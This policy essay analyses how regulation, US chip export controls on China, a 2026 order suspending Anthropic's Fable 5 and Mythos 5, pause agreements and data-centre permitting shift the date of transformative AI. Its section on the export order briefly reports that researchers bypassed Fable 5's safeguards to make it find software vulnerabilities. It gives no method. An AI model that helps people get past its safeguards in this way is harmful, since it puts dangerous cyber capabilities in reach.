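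O'Keefe and Frazier think AI will make compliance cheaper. Future systems could test models, write the reports the law requires, watch for incidents and notify regulators. The two say they are generally on opposite sides of the regulation debate, and Frazier has urged Congress to override state AI laws, so their agreement here is somewhat more persuasive. They propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work cheaply. This would also help start-ups, which have more trouble covering fixed costs than large companies do.

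However, a trigger would keep the rule from taking effect until AI was fairly capable, and some of the dangers might come first. A law written to catch early misuse of AI in hacking, for example, could take effect after the misuse had begun. Automation also can't shorten a delay that the law imposes directly, such as a 90-day waiting period. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that some costs would remain, and they expect larger ones than the law professor Paul Ohm does. Ohm argues that the cost of most compliance will fall close to zero.

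### The export order that took two models offline

In June 2026 the US government forced two models off the market without using any AI safety law. On June 9 Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on June 12 to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

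The Commerce Department issued the order under export control law. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known American use of these powers against a particular frontier model. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed the executive order that made government vetting of new models voluntary.

The reason for the order is disputed. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says weaker models, including some from its competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that the government never published its letter and that most accounts were second-hand, many from people with a stake in the matter. One report said officials also feared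 that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says nobody raised this with it.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 after almost 19 days. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often.

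The delay was much shorter than the EU's wait for Claude 3 Opus, but it affected a model already on sale and customers everywhere, including in the United States. No state frontier law gives officials a comparable power, and the European Commission could not yet use its own. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does.

The order may also have slowed development a little, since it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. If every researcher had gone back to an older model for 19 days, the formula for waiting periods would give a loss of about two to six days, depending on how much better the new models were. The real loss was probably smaller because the order did not cover American staff, though some people had to spend those weeks on the new filter and on talks with the government.

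A long ban would have mattered more. Ball argues that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI worldwide, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve only the customers Washington approves. If investors expected such security orders often, they might fund fewer chips, which would delay the next generation of models as well as sales of the current one.

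After the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised computing power and staff for the tests. This gives the government a larger part in each release, though no statute limits how long its tests may take. Hoefer points out that rules made through individual enforcement decisions skip the public consultation that normally comes before a regulation.

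## If one country slows down or is cut off from chips, what happens to the others?

American export controls on advanced chips are the largest test of a policy meant to slow AI development. The June order against Fable and Mythos took finished models off the market for less than three weeks, while the chip controls have restricted the main input to Chinese AI for four years. The controls could do little to slow the frontier, because American companies are advancing it. They affect the date of transformative AI mainly by changing how long the United States could slow down before a Chinese developer overtook it.

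### The controls since 2022

The United States first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, citing national security. In 2023 it stopped Chinese AI companies from ordering Nvidia's best chips through affiliates abroad, and many began renting computing power from data centres in South-east Asia instead, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Nvidia could still sell China a weaker chip, the H20. In March 2025, Somala argued in *Ban the H20* that this was a serious gap in the controls, because the H20 was good enough to run models and running them had become an important part of improving them.

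On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already serving such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission.

The new rule closes a large gap. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* quotes an Institute for Progress estimate that computing power rented abroad makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. Part of the remaining shortage is Beijing's own choice. Washington has approved sales of Nvidia's H200, but China has in effect blocked imports to push companies towards domestic chips. The evidence since 2022 therefore comes from controls with large gaps, and the tighter controls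 are only a few weeks old.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index to measure how many months the best Chinese model trails the leading American one. For each day, it counts the time since the leading American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model does that day, treating scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months. It ranged from four months to fourteen and was widest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

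Government testers get similar results. In April 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks, and both performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026.

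Some observers think China has almost closed the gap with the United States. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute responded with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But K3 was far behind the leading American models at the more specialised task of exploiting software vulnerabilities when the British and American institutes tested it together, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

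Comparing release dates also makes Chinese companies look closer to American ones than they are. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, adds about two months to the American lead for this reason.

All these figures are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. A government considering whether to slow its own companies needs the forward-looking figure, which is harder to estimate because it depends on the follower's future chip supply.

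### Why a steady gap does not show that the controls failed

After four years of controls, Chinese developers are still only a few months behind, but they might be even closer without the controls. We can't use the index to check this because its data begin in January 2023, after the first controls.

Copying could also keep the gap steady even if the controls hurt. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers (CNAS 2026). Many companies legitimately distill their own models, but American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling American models without permission. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader, because Chinese companies also benefit from published research, stolen secrets and training data that gets cheaper a few months after Americans have paid for it. A company that drafts can stay a similar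 distance behind even with far fewer chips. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steady lag fits a cycle of copying better than independent innovation. The institute campaigns on this issue, but the mechanism is plausible.

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, by the institute's estimate, which leaves a gap close to the seven months that Epoch AI observes.

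The first step is consistent with figures from elsewhere. If the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as the estimates cited earlier suggest, effective compute grows about tenfold a year. A sixteenfold lead then equals a little over 14 months of growth.

The sixteenfold ratio is also plausible, although the ratio between the two countries is smaller. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74% and China's at 14%, or about five to one. But both countries divide their chips among many companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that Google alone had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%.

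The second step, the estimate that distillation recovers 6.5 months, is much weaker. It rests on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, and closely fits the observed gap only if that gap is seven months. If the gap is nine months, as ChinaTalk suspects, either distillation recovers only about four months or the compute lead is worth more than 13. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict models because of it. Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture.

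The controls also don't explain the whole compute lead. Kyle Chan told Congress in April that Chinese start-ups are short of capital as well as chips, and the AI Futures Project cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. If American companies would have had a fourfold lead without the controls, the controls account for the remaining factor of four, or two doublings. The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of compute is worth just over three months, so the controls would add about six and a half months to the lead before accounting for copying, and perhaps three after. This is a guess, since Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought the best chips. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful", but it competes with the companies they restrict.

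### Can efficiency make up for missing chips?

DeepSeek's models are the main evidence that a country with fewer chips can keep up. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 3 took almost 90 times as many operations as training DeepSeek-R1, which came out a month earlier, yet the two models scored about the same on the index.

This shows that a company with few chips can stay near the frontier, but not that it can lead. xAI may have used its chips badly, and the comparison leaves out the experiments behind each model. Methods that save compute also spread to companies with more of it, which can then use them in larger training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, such spillovers can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release. But Epoch doubts that spillovers are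 enough for laboratories with little compute to keep up, and no Chinese model led its index between 2023 and the end of 2025.

### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

Martin Lau, Tencent's president, recently told analysts that the shortage would slow training of the company's Hunyuan models and delay updates. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Both had reason to manage investors' expectations, but no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness.

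Smaller companies have more to lose. According to anonymous insiders cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad and expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses that access entirely. Companies like Moonshot are also unprofitable and need new models to raise money, so a late release could cut the budget for the next model.

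Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, missed its planned November release of its flagship GLM-5.5. The rule on overseas data centres can't be the main reason, since it took effect only that month. One insider blamed American defences against distillation, at least in part. Chan, who wrote the testimony, told VOA that blocking distillation mostly hurts post-training in the near term, while losing overseas computing power hurts the big pretraining runs behind flagship models.

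The new restrictions have barely affected Chinese companies that only build applications, because few of them train their own models. The restrictions therefore delay AI development in China much more than they delay widespread use.

If China lost all its rented compute, the Institute for Progress's conversion from compute to delay implies about six more weeks of delay on average, or almost three months if smuggling stopped as well. The delay would be much longer than average for Moonshot and shorter for companies with stockpiles. Blocking distillation could add several more months. Anthropic says its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that code written by American models stays visible to anyone who pays for access.

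The coming year should therefore be a better test of the controls than the past four. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group calls 2027 critical for finding out whether Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs. In June Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027. If none does until late 2027, that will greatly strengthen the case that copying and rented chips had been hiding the effect of the controls.

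### If the United States slowed down alone

If Chinese companies depend on American models, slowing those models might slow everybody. In *America First*, mtslive points out that some people argue both that China copies American AI and that China would race ahead if America paused, although the two claims are in tension. ChinaTalk tests this with two scenarios.

In the first, the government restricts the compute American companies may use for research or their use of AI to automate it. ChinaTalk concludes that this would erase a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability multiplies the compute needed.

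The size of the cut matters a lot, though. If American companies halved their research compute, their sixteenfold advantage would become eightfold and they would lose about three months of their 13-month lead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that the same cut would delay the end of the 18-month path by about four months. If American companies cut capability research from half of their compute to 5%, as the AI Futures Project proposes, they would have only 1.6 times as much research compute as Chinese companies that still spent half of theirs. Their lead would then be about two months, and copying could remove some of it.

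In the second scenario, companies build models at the usual pace but hold them back longer for safety tests. Suppose copying American models saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies delay each release by an extra six months. Chinese companies then get new models to copy about six months later, so the true gap stays about the same or even grows. The delay slows Chinese development, but ChinaTalk does not count it as pacing because it does not slow American development.

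What happens if the leader stops completely? Gan assumes that the follower advances through its own research at speed *a* and through copying, which closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Without copying, T would simply be G/a, the gap divided by the follower's speed. With copying, the follower starts fast and slows down as it runs out of things to copy. A follower that is six months behind and gets 80% of its initial progress from copying takes about 12 months to catch up. The AI Futures Project supplied both the six and the 12, and Gan worked backwards to the 80%, so the equation explains the year of catch-up time without confirming it.

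A follower that overtakes the leader has nobody left to copy, and in Gan's scenario its own research then runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. If the leader paused for three years while the follower continued, the follower would pass it, but the leader would restart with 64 times its original compute and still finish first, in month 39.6 instead of month 18. Even a unilateral pause would therefore delay the frontier by almost two years under these assumptions, which favor the leader. A follower six months behind with the same compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months through its own research alone.

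Slowing down can also make catastrophe more likely if a rival keeps going. Gan finds that a risk ceiling or a 21-month lag in the models used for research makes the leader's own development safer, but raises the worldwide probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97% with the ceiling and 87% with the lag. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous, which gives a follower with less safety knowledge time to catch up. Holding capability research at 5% of compute and safety at 25% from the start spreads the delay out and lowers the probability to 41%. The percentages are illustrative, but the result is a serious argument against slowing down alone at the last moment.

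### Is every month of speed needed?

Many politicians would reject any such slowdown. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls their position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 but Congress did not enact, warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China.

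The best reason to take a delay seriously is that AI may soon accelerate its own development. In Gan's scenario, half of the capability gain comes in the last three months, so a country three months behind could have made only half of the gain when its rival finishes.

Abiri replies that technological leads don't last, that good rules cost little, and that deregulation makes countries less secure by spreading dangerous capabilities. The evidence for the first point is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The gap has closed far less when measured in months. And if leads disappear quickly, a country that slows down also loses its lead quickly, so the point doesn't clearly favour regulation.

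The second point is stronger for the laws that legislators have passed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls their typical requirements "relatively cheap". It estimates that a tenfold compute lead is worth one to two years, so a few days of compliance work a year hardly matter. But this argument supports only rules that cause little delay. A policy that holds the frontier back by a year would use up at least half of that lead, and its supporters have to show that the safety gained is worth the lost time.

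Amodei proposes tightening export controls to widen the US lead over China, then using that lead to slow AI development. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington who favoured this how large the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the fear of losing to China rests partly on weak evidence. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace missing chips. If no lead ever feels large enough, export controls will delay Chinese AI without ever leading the United States to slow its own.

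### Why an agreement to pause gets harder to keep

If both countries stopped, neither would have to fall behind, but each would need to know that the other had really stopped. This gets harder over time because compute keeps growing. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months even during a pause, so a country's research capacity, which grows with the square root of compute, doubles every year. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes work can reach the frontier as it stood when the pause began.

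| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed to deter it (expected findings per month) | Worth the cost to both countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The catch-up time is also the time the leader has to notice and restart. If inspectors uncover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* findings a month, they catch a cheat within *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A country does better by complying when *m* is at least ξ/w, where ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. Gan assumes national payoffs that make ξ about 0.38, and a monitoring cost at which neither country would pay for more than 0.056 findings a month. Dividing ξ by that rate gives a minimum window of 6.9 months. The agreement reaches that minimum after 18.9 months.

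The date depends heavily on those inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would be worth keeping until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would sign. If both countries also verifiably did the same safety research, the agreement would last until month 25.5. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, it would last only until month 10.9. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040, which would require much cheaper monitoring or a far greater gain from cooperation than Gan assumes.

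Export controls and better security could give the leader more time to respond. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the initial 12 months, and halving the rate at which it copies adds 2.9. A treaty could also keep that time from running out by freezing both research and the number of chips, but governments would then have to control chip production as well as data centres.

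Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Inspectors in a data centre may also learn secrets that a country wants to keep from its rival. Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that this problem is why arms control agreements are rare. If the same holds for AI, both countries might refuse inspections even if monitoring would use few resources.

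## Can governments bring transformative AI forward?

Fear of losing to China makes governments reluctant to slow AI companies and also leads them to try to speed AI up. Governments can fund research, chips and data centres, and they can remove obstacles that companies can't easily overcome with money, such as slow permits and a shortage of electricity. Removing obstacles probably matters more, because companies already spend so much that public money adds little.

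### Public and private money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Most of it pays for AI data centres and their servers. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) puts the total at about three times what the four spent two years earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down.

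PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds Oracle and puts the five companies' capital spending at $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, or about $2.5 billion a day. The best-known public programmes look small by comparison.

| Public programme | What it pays for | Size | Days of the five companies' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies' AI research, mid-2020s | Grants and government laboratories | Roughly $3 billion a year | 1 |
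| US CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 | Grants for chip factories | $39 billion | 16 |
| Third phase of China's national chip fund, 2024 | Stakes in Chinese chip companies | 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) | 19 |
| EU fund for AI "gigafactories", announced in 2025 | Large data centres for training AI | €20 billion (about $21 billion at the time) | 8 |

The programmes spread most of this money over several years, so the public share of any one year's spending is even smaller. The table also leaves out support that is hard to count, such as cheap loans from Chinese state banks.

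In the Gulf, state-backed companies do much of the investing, which blurs the line between public and private money. The largest project, a campus in Abu Dhabi announced in May 2025, has a planned capacity of five gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In the United States, the research firm SemiAnalysis expects companies to add 62.2 GW of data-centre capacity in 2028.

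### How much would have happened anyway?

A subsidy brings AI forward only if it produces compute that would not otherwise exist. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020, two years before the CHIPS Act became law. TSMC was hoping for government support, but the Act's grants can't be the whole reason for the factory.

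In a 2018 review of research on state and local business incentives, the economist Timothy Bartik estimated that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the companies that receive them. Even those companies may only move a project from Ohio to Texas, which doesn't change when transformative AI arrives. Bartik's estimate covers businesses in general, and no comparable study seems to exist for AI data centres or for any of the national programmes in the table.

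The Abu Dhabi campus may also move compute rather than add to it. If Nvidia sells every advanced chip it can get made, each chip sent to Abu Dhabi is one that American buyers don't get. The campus then adds compute only if those buyers would have lacked the powered data center space to run the chip.

Public money may do more in China, where start-ups are short of capital. But they are also short of advanced chips, and more funding won't help them get chips that nobody will sell them.

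American companies may come to need help as well, because they are starting to spend more than they earn. According to PYMNTS Intelligence, the five companies' capital spending in the latest quarter exceeded the cash from their operations by $31.8 billion, and only Microsoft generated enough cash to cover its own spending. Tax rules have helped since 2025 by letting American companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it, rather than over several years. At a 21% tax rate and 8% interest, taking a five-year deduction at once is worth about 3% of the price of a server. If companies spent the whole saving on more servers, the extra compute would equal about nine days of growth at the recent pace.

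### Permits, power and people

Companies with enough money to build data centres often can't build them fast enough. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) finds that slow construction is already delaying nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027 and 2028 beyond its planned year. When there are too few data centres, extra spending mainly raises the price of existing ones, while faster construction or grid connection lets companies start using their chips sooner.

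A large data centre needs environmental permits, a power supply and usually a grid connection. Developers slow each other down by requesting connections they may never use. In Texas, connection requests total 474 GW, more than five times the state grid's record demand. When the grid operator, ERCOT, sorted the queue in September 2026, it placed only 66.4 GW in its top tier, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

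A Texas law, Senate Bill 6, is meant to shorten the queue for grid connections. Applicants must prove that they control a site, disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, and accept being cut off in an emergency, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026). According to Rystad Energy, developers who sign contracts in Virginia from January will have to commit for 14 years and post up to $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt site. These rules make building more expensive, but they could also get serious projects connected sooner by driving out speculative ones. It is too early to tell whether they have.

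About half of the data center capacity that developers plan to build in Texas would generate at least some of its own power. That shortens or avoids the wait for a grid connection, but gas plants need air permits from the state's environmental agency, so a governor can still delay them. President Trump's executive order to ease federal permitting doesn't remove such state controls.

Immigration policy affects the supply of researchers. Under the formula used earlier for software progress, in which research labour has an exponent of 0.55, a laboratory with 10% more researchers and the same chips would progress about 5% faster. That saves a little under three weeks a year. The worldwide gain would be smaller if the added researchers had left a rival laboratory abroad. In September 2025, the United States made recruiting from abroad more expensive by putting a $100,000 fee on new applications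 for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use.

### Texas and the campaign against data centres

Texas, which has about a quarter of planned American data centre capacity, paused approvals twice in 2026. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking a grid connection, and the grid operator ERCOT stopped approving connections for those of 75 megawatts or more. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centres could face delays but that the order did not cover many other projects. On September 21 Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres until the audit was complete.

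The agency resumed issuing permits on November 16. The first appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project. The grid pause seems to have continued, because as of November 28 National Law Review knew of no public notice that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT's audit reports are due by December 10.

Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new pause on data-center permits from January 19 until the legislature passes protections. Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) quotes an environmental policy expert who says this is largely within her authority. Ending the industry's tax breaks would need the legislature, where Republicans still control the Senate. Hinojosa has also said she doesn't think she can stop already approved projects, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. A bill with majority support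 in the Texas Senate would set rules on cooling, water, the grid and tax breaks from September 2027.

Opposition to data centres extends well beyond Texas. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures about data centres and backed a restriction or ban in all but one, according to *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026). Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has promised a statewide pause by executive order. There seems to be no published estimate of how many gigawatts the local measures affect.

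A federal bill from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt construction of new data centres nationwide until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI's dangers. It has not left committee, according to NDTV (2026). If the new Congress passed it, Trump, who describes himself as "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", could veto it.

### How much capacity is at risk?

Analysts' estimates differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. Goldman Sachs, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums* (2026), says that about 45% of planned American data center capacity is in states where Democrats are likely to add restrictions. That figure covers all the capacity exposed to new rules, including projects that would go ahead anyway and projects that would never have been built. Companies have announced 300 GW for 2027 to 2030, but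 Rystad Energy expects them to complete only 121 GW.

UBS estimates that construction pauses could put about 30% of the data-center capacity due in 2028 at risk, according to CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans*. Hinojosa's win could stall 13 GW in Texas alone, investment adviser Gordon Johnson told CBS News in *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*.

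Rystad Energy estimates that a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW of capacity. Extending it by a year would delay more than 10 GW and leave the United States with about 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177. Most of the delayed capacity would still be running by the end of 2030. The effect is small because most pauses apply only to projects awaiting approval, which make up 16% of the capacity Rystad expects.

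Timing explains much of this. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), the SemiAnalysis study behind the 62.2 GW forecast, found that builders had already started on about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 2027 in the top 20 states. They had not started on most of the capacity due in 2028. A pause in early 2027 would therefore have little effect on new capacity that year and more in 2028.

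The two forecasts also disagree about the size of the boom. Rystad's figures imply about 72 GW of new capacity in 2027 and 2028 together, while SemiAnalysis expects at least 96 GW. The difference is more than twice the largest effect Rystad attributes to a Texas pause.

### Why share prices are a poor guide

On November 5, two days after the midterms, the Nasdaq fell 5.5% and the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, their worst day since April 2025. Seven of the largest technology companies together lost about $1 trillion in value. Nvidia fell about 9%, and its competitor AMD fell more than 17%. The next day, the Nasdaq recovered 1.1%, and AMD rose about 11%.

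A company's share price reflects the profits investors expect it to make, not how much compute the industry will build. When construction slows, Nvidia sells fewer chips, but its customers may keep more of their cash. Shares in the biggest buyers held up on the day after the election because some investors thought slower building would restrain spending. The strategist Seema Shah wrote in a research note quoted by CBS News that higher costs for new sites could also make existing data centres more valuable.

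Investors were also worried before the election. The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their quarterly results, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Finance.ua (*Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*). Stephen Brown of Capital Economics says that justifying the spending would take about $2 trillion a year in AI revenue by the early 2030s, which he thinks very unlikely (CBS News, *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026)). If he is right, construction will slow with or without new rules, and it will be hard to tell the election's effect from that of disappointing sales.

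Still, falling share prices can slow development by making money harder to raise. This matters more now that several of the largest companies spend more than they earn. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. If Alphabet's share price fell by a tenth, it would have to issue about 11% more shares to raise the same amount. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months.

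The companies have also signed contracts that are hard to escape. Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* puts the future lease and purchase commitments of the five largest spenders at more than $3 trillion, though some of these are unrelated to data centres and some leases run for 30 years. The most direct evidence of a reaction is a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's leaders discussed whether to lower expectations for next year's building programme, though nobody has reported that they did so.

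### Can rules speed up development?

The prospect of restrictions can lead developers to build sooner. Permits resumed in Texas two months before Hinojosa takes office, and Rystad Energy points out that developers have reason to apply for stormwater permits before they need them, so that they can clear land before a new pause. It estimates that early filing could reduce the capacity delayed by a new pause from about 3 GW to as little as 1.5 GW. That would make the pause less effective but wouldn't bring capacity forward compared with having no pause. It isn't yet known how many developers have filed early.

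Clear rules might also help by letting companies commit money without fearing that the law will change. The closest evidence comes from data protection law in Europe, where clearer guidance may be one reason that delays became rarer, but this evidence concerns release dates. Texas's utility regulator has proposed a standard contract for connecting large users to the grid, which could save negotiation over each project but is still open for comment.

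People may also buy more AI if they trust it, which would pay for more chips. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs to justify mandatory testing. His argument is mainly about safety, but people fly more readily because they trust that aircraft are inspected. Large companies don't seem to be waiting for such rules, however. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July 2026, and none planned to cut their AI budget.

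Trust may matter more for getting permission to build. Amodei thinks hostility to data centres largely reflects wider worries about AI and the economy, and says AI companies should cover the electricity price rises they cause. Most of the winning candidates Rystad Energy looked at had campaigned to make data centres pay their grid costs, and fewer wanted to block the centres. A law that made companies pay might therefore prevent some bans, but nobody has tested this.

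Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state ones, would save AI companies from complying with several sets of rules. The House's proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws never took effect, so there is no result to measure. The possible gain looks small, because the earlier estimates suggest that even removing compliance altogether would save only a few days of progress a year. A law that overrode only state rules on AI models would also leave governors free to pause data centres.

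Governments could unintentionally speed up development by funding another competitor. In Gan's model, three laboratories racing for a commercial prize finish in 18 months, compared with 69 months if they all follow the same rule limiting their research, though these numbers are illustrative. Adding laboratories gives each a stronger motive to race, but in some versions of the model the added danger leads each to devote less of its compute to research. A subsidised newcomer that never got near the frontier would probably change little.

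### From investment to an earlier or later date

Spending on servers and networking equipment adds compute much sooner than spending on data centres, if a powered building is ready. In the third quarter, about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on this equipment and the other 35% on data centres. Meta will start paying to lease two large sites in Texas and Louisiana only in 2028 and 2029.

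If the industry spent a quarter less on new compute in 2027 than it otherwise would, about the difference between the four largest companies spending $740 billion and $1 trillion, the stock of AI chips at the end of the year would be about 18% smaller. This assumes the stock would otherwise grow 3.3-fold during the year, so that about 70% of the chips in use at the end would be new. The industry would then reach any given amount of compute about two months later. Some of the 2027 money pays for buildings that open later, so part of that delay would appear only in 2028 or 2029.

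The same method gives small numbers for the policies above:

| Change | Effect on compute | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Government spends $39 billion on AI servers in one year, and companies don't cut their own purchases | About 4% more | 11 days earlier |
| Texas pause continues for an extra year, on Rystad Energy's figures for 2029 | About 4% less | 12 days later |
| All the 2028 capacity that UBS considers at risk disappears | About an eighth less | 6 weeks later |

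The last two rows assume that a given cut in electrical capacity cuts compute by the same percentage. If a power shortage slowed compute growth to 1.6-fold a year, each shift would be about two and a half times as long, because the industry would need more time to make up the same shortfall.

Gan's equation gives a similar picture for a laboratory already close to automating its own research. If the laboratory had *m* times as much compute throughout, it would finish in

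T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/√m)

months. With *m* equal to 1, this is 18 months. A government that supplied 10% more compute would save about two weeks, and one that doubled the laboratory's compute would save about three and a half months. Doubling the compute of a leading American company would cost far more than any of the programmes in the first table.

A developer short of data centres can choose to serve fewer customers so that its researchers keep their chips. This would delay widespread use more than development, although lost sales would eventually reduce what the developer could spend on research.

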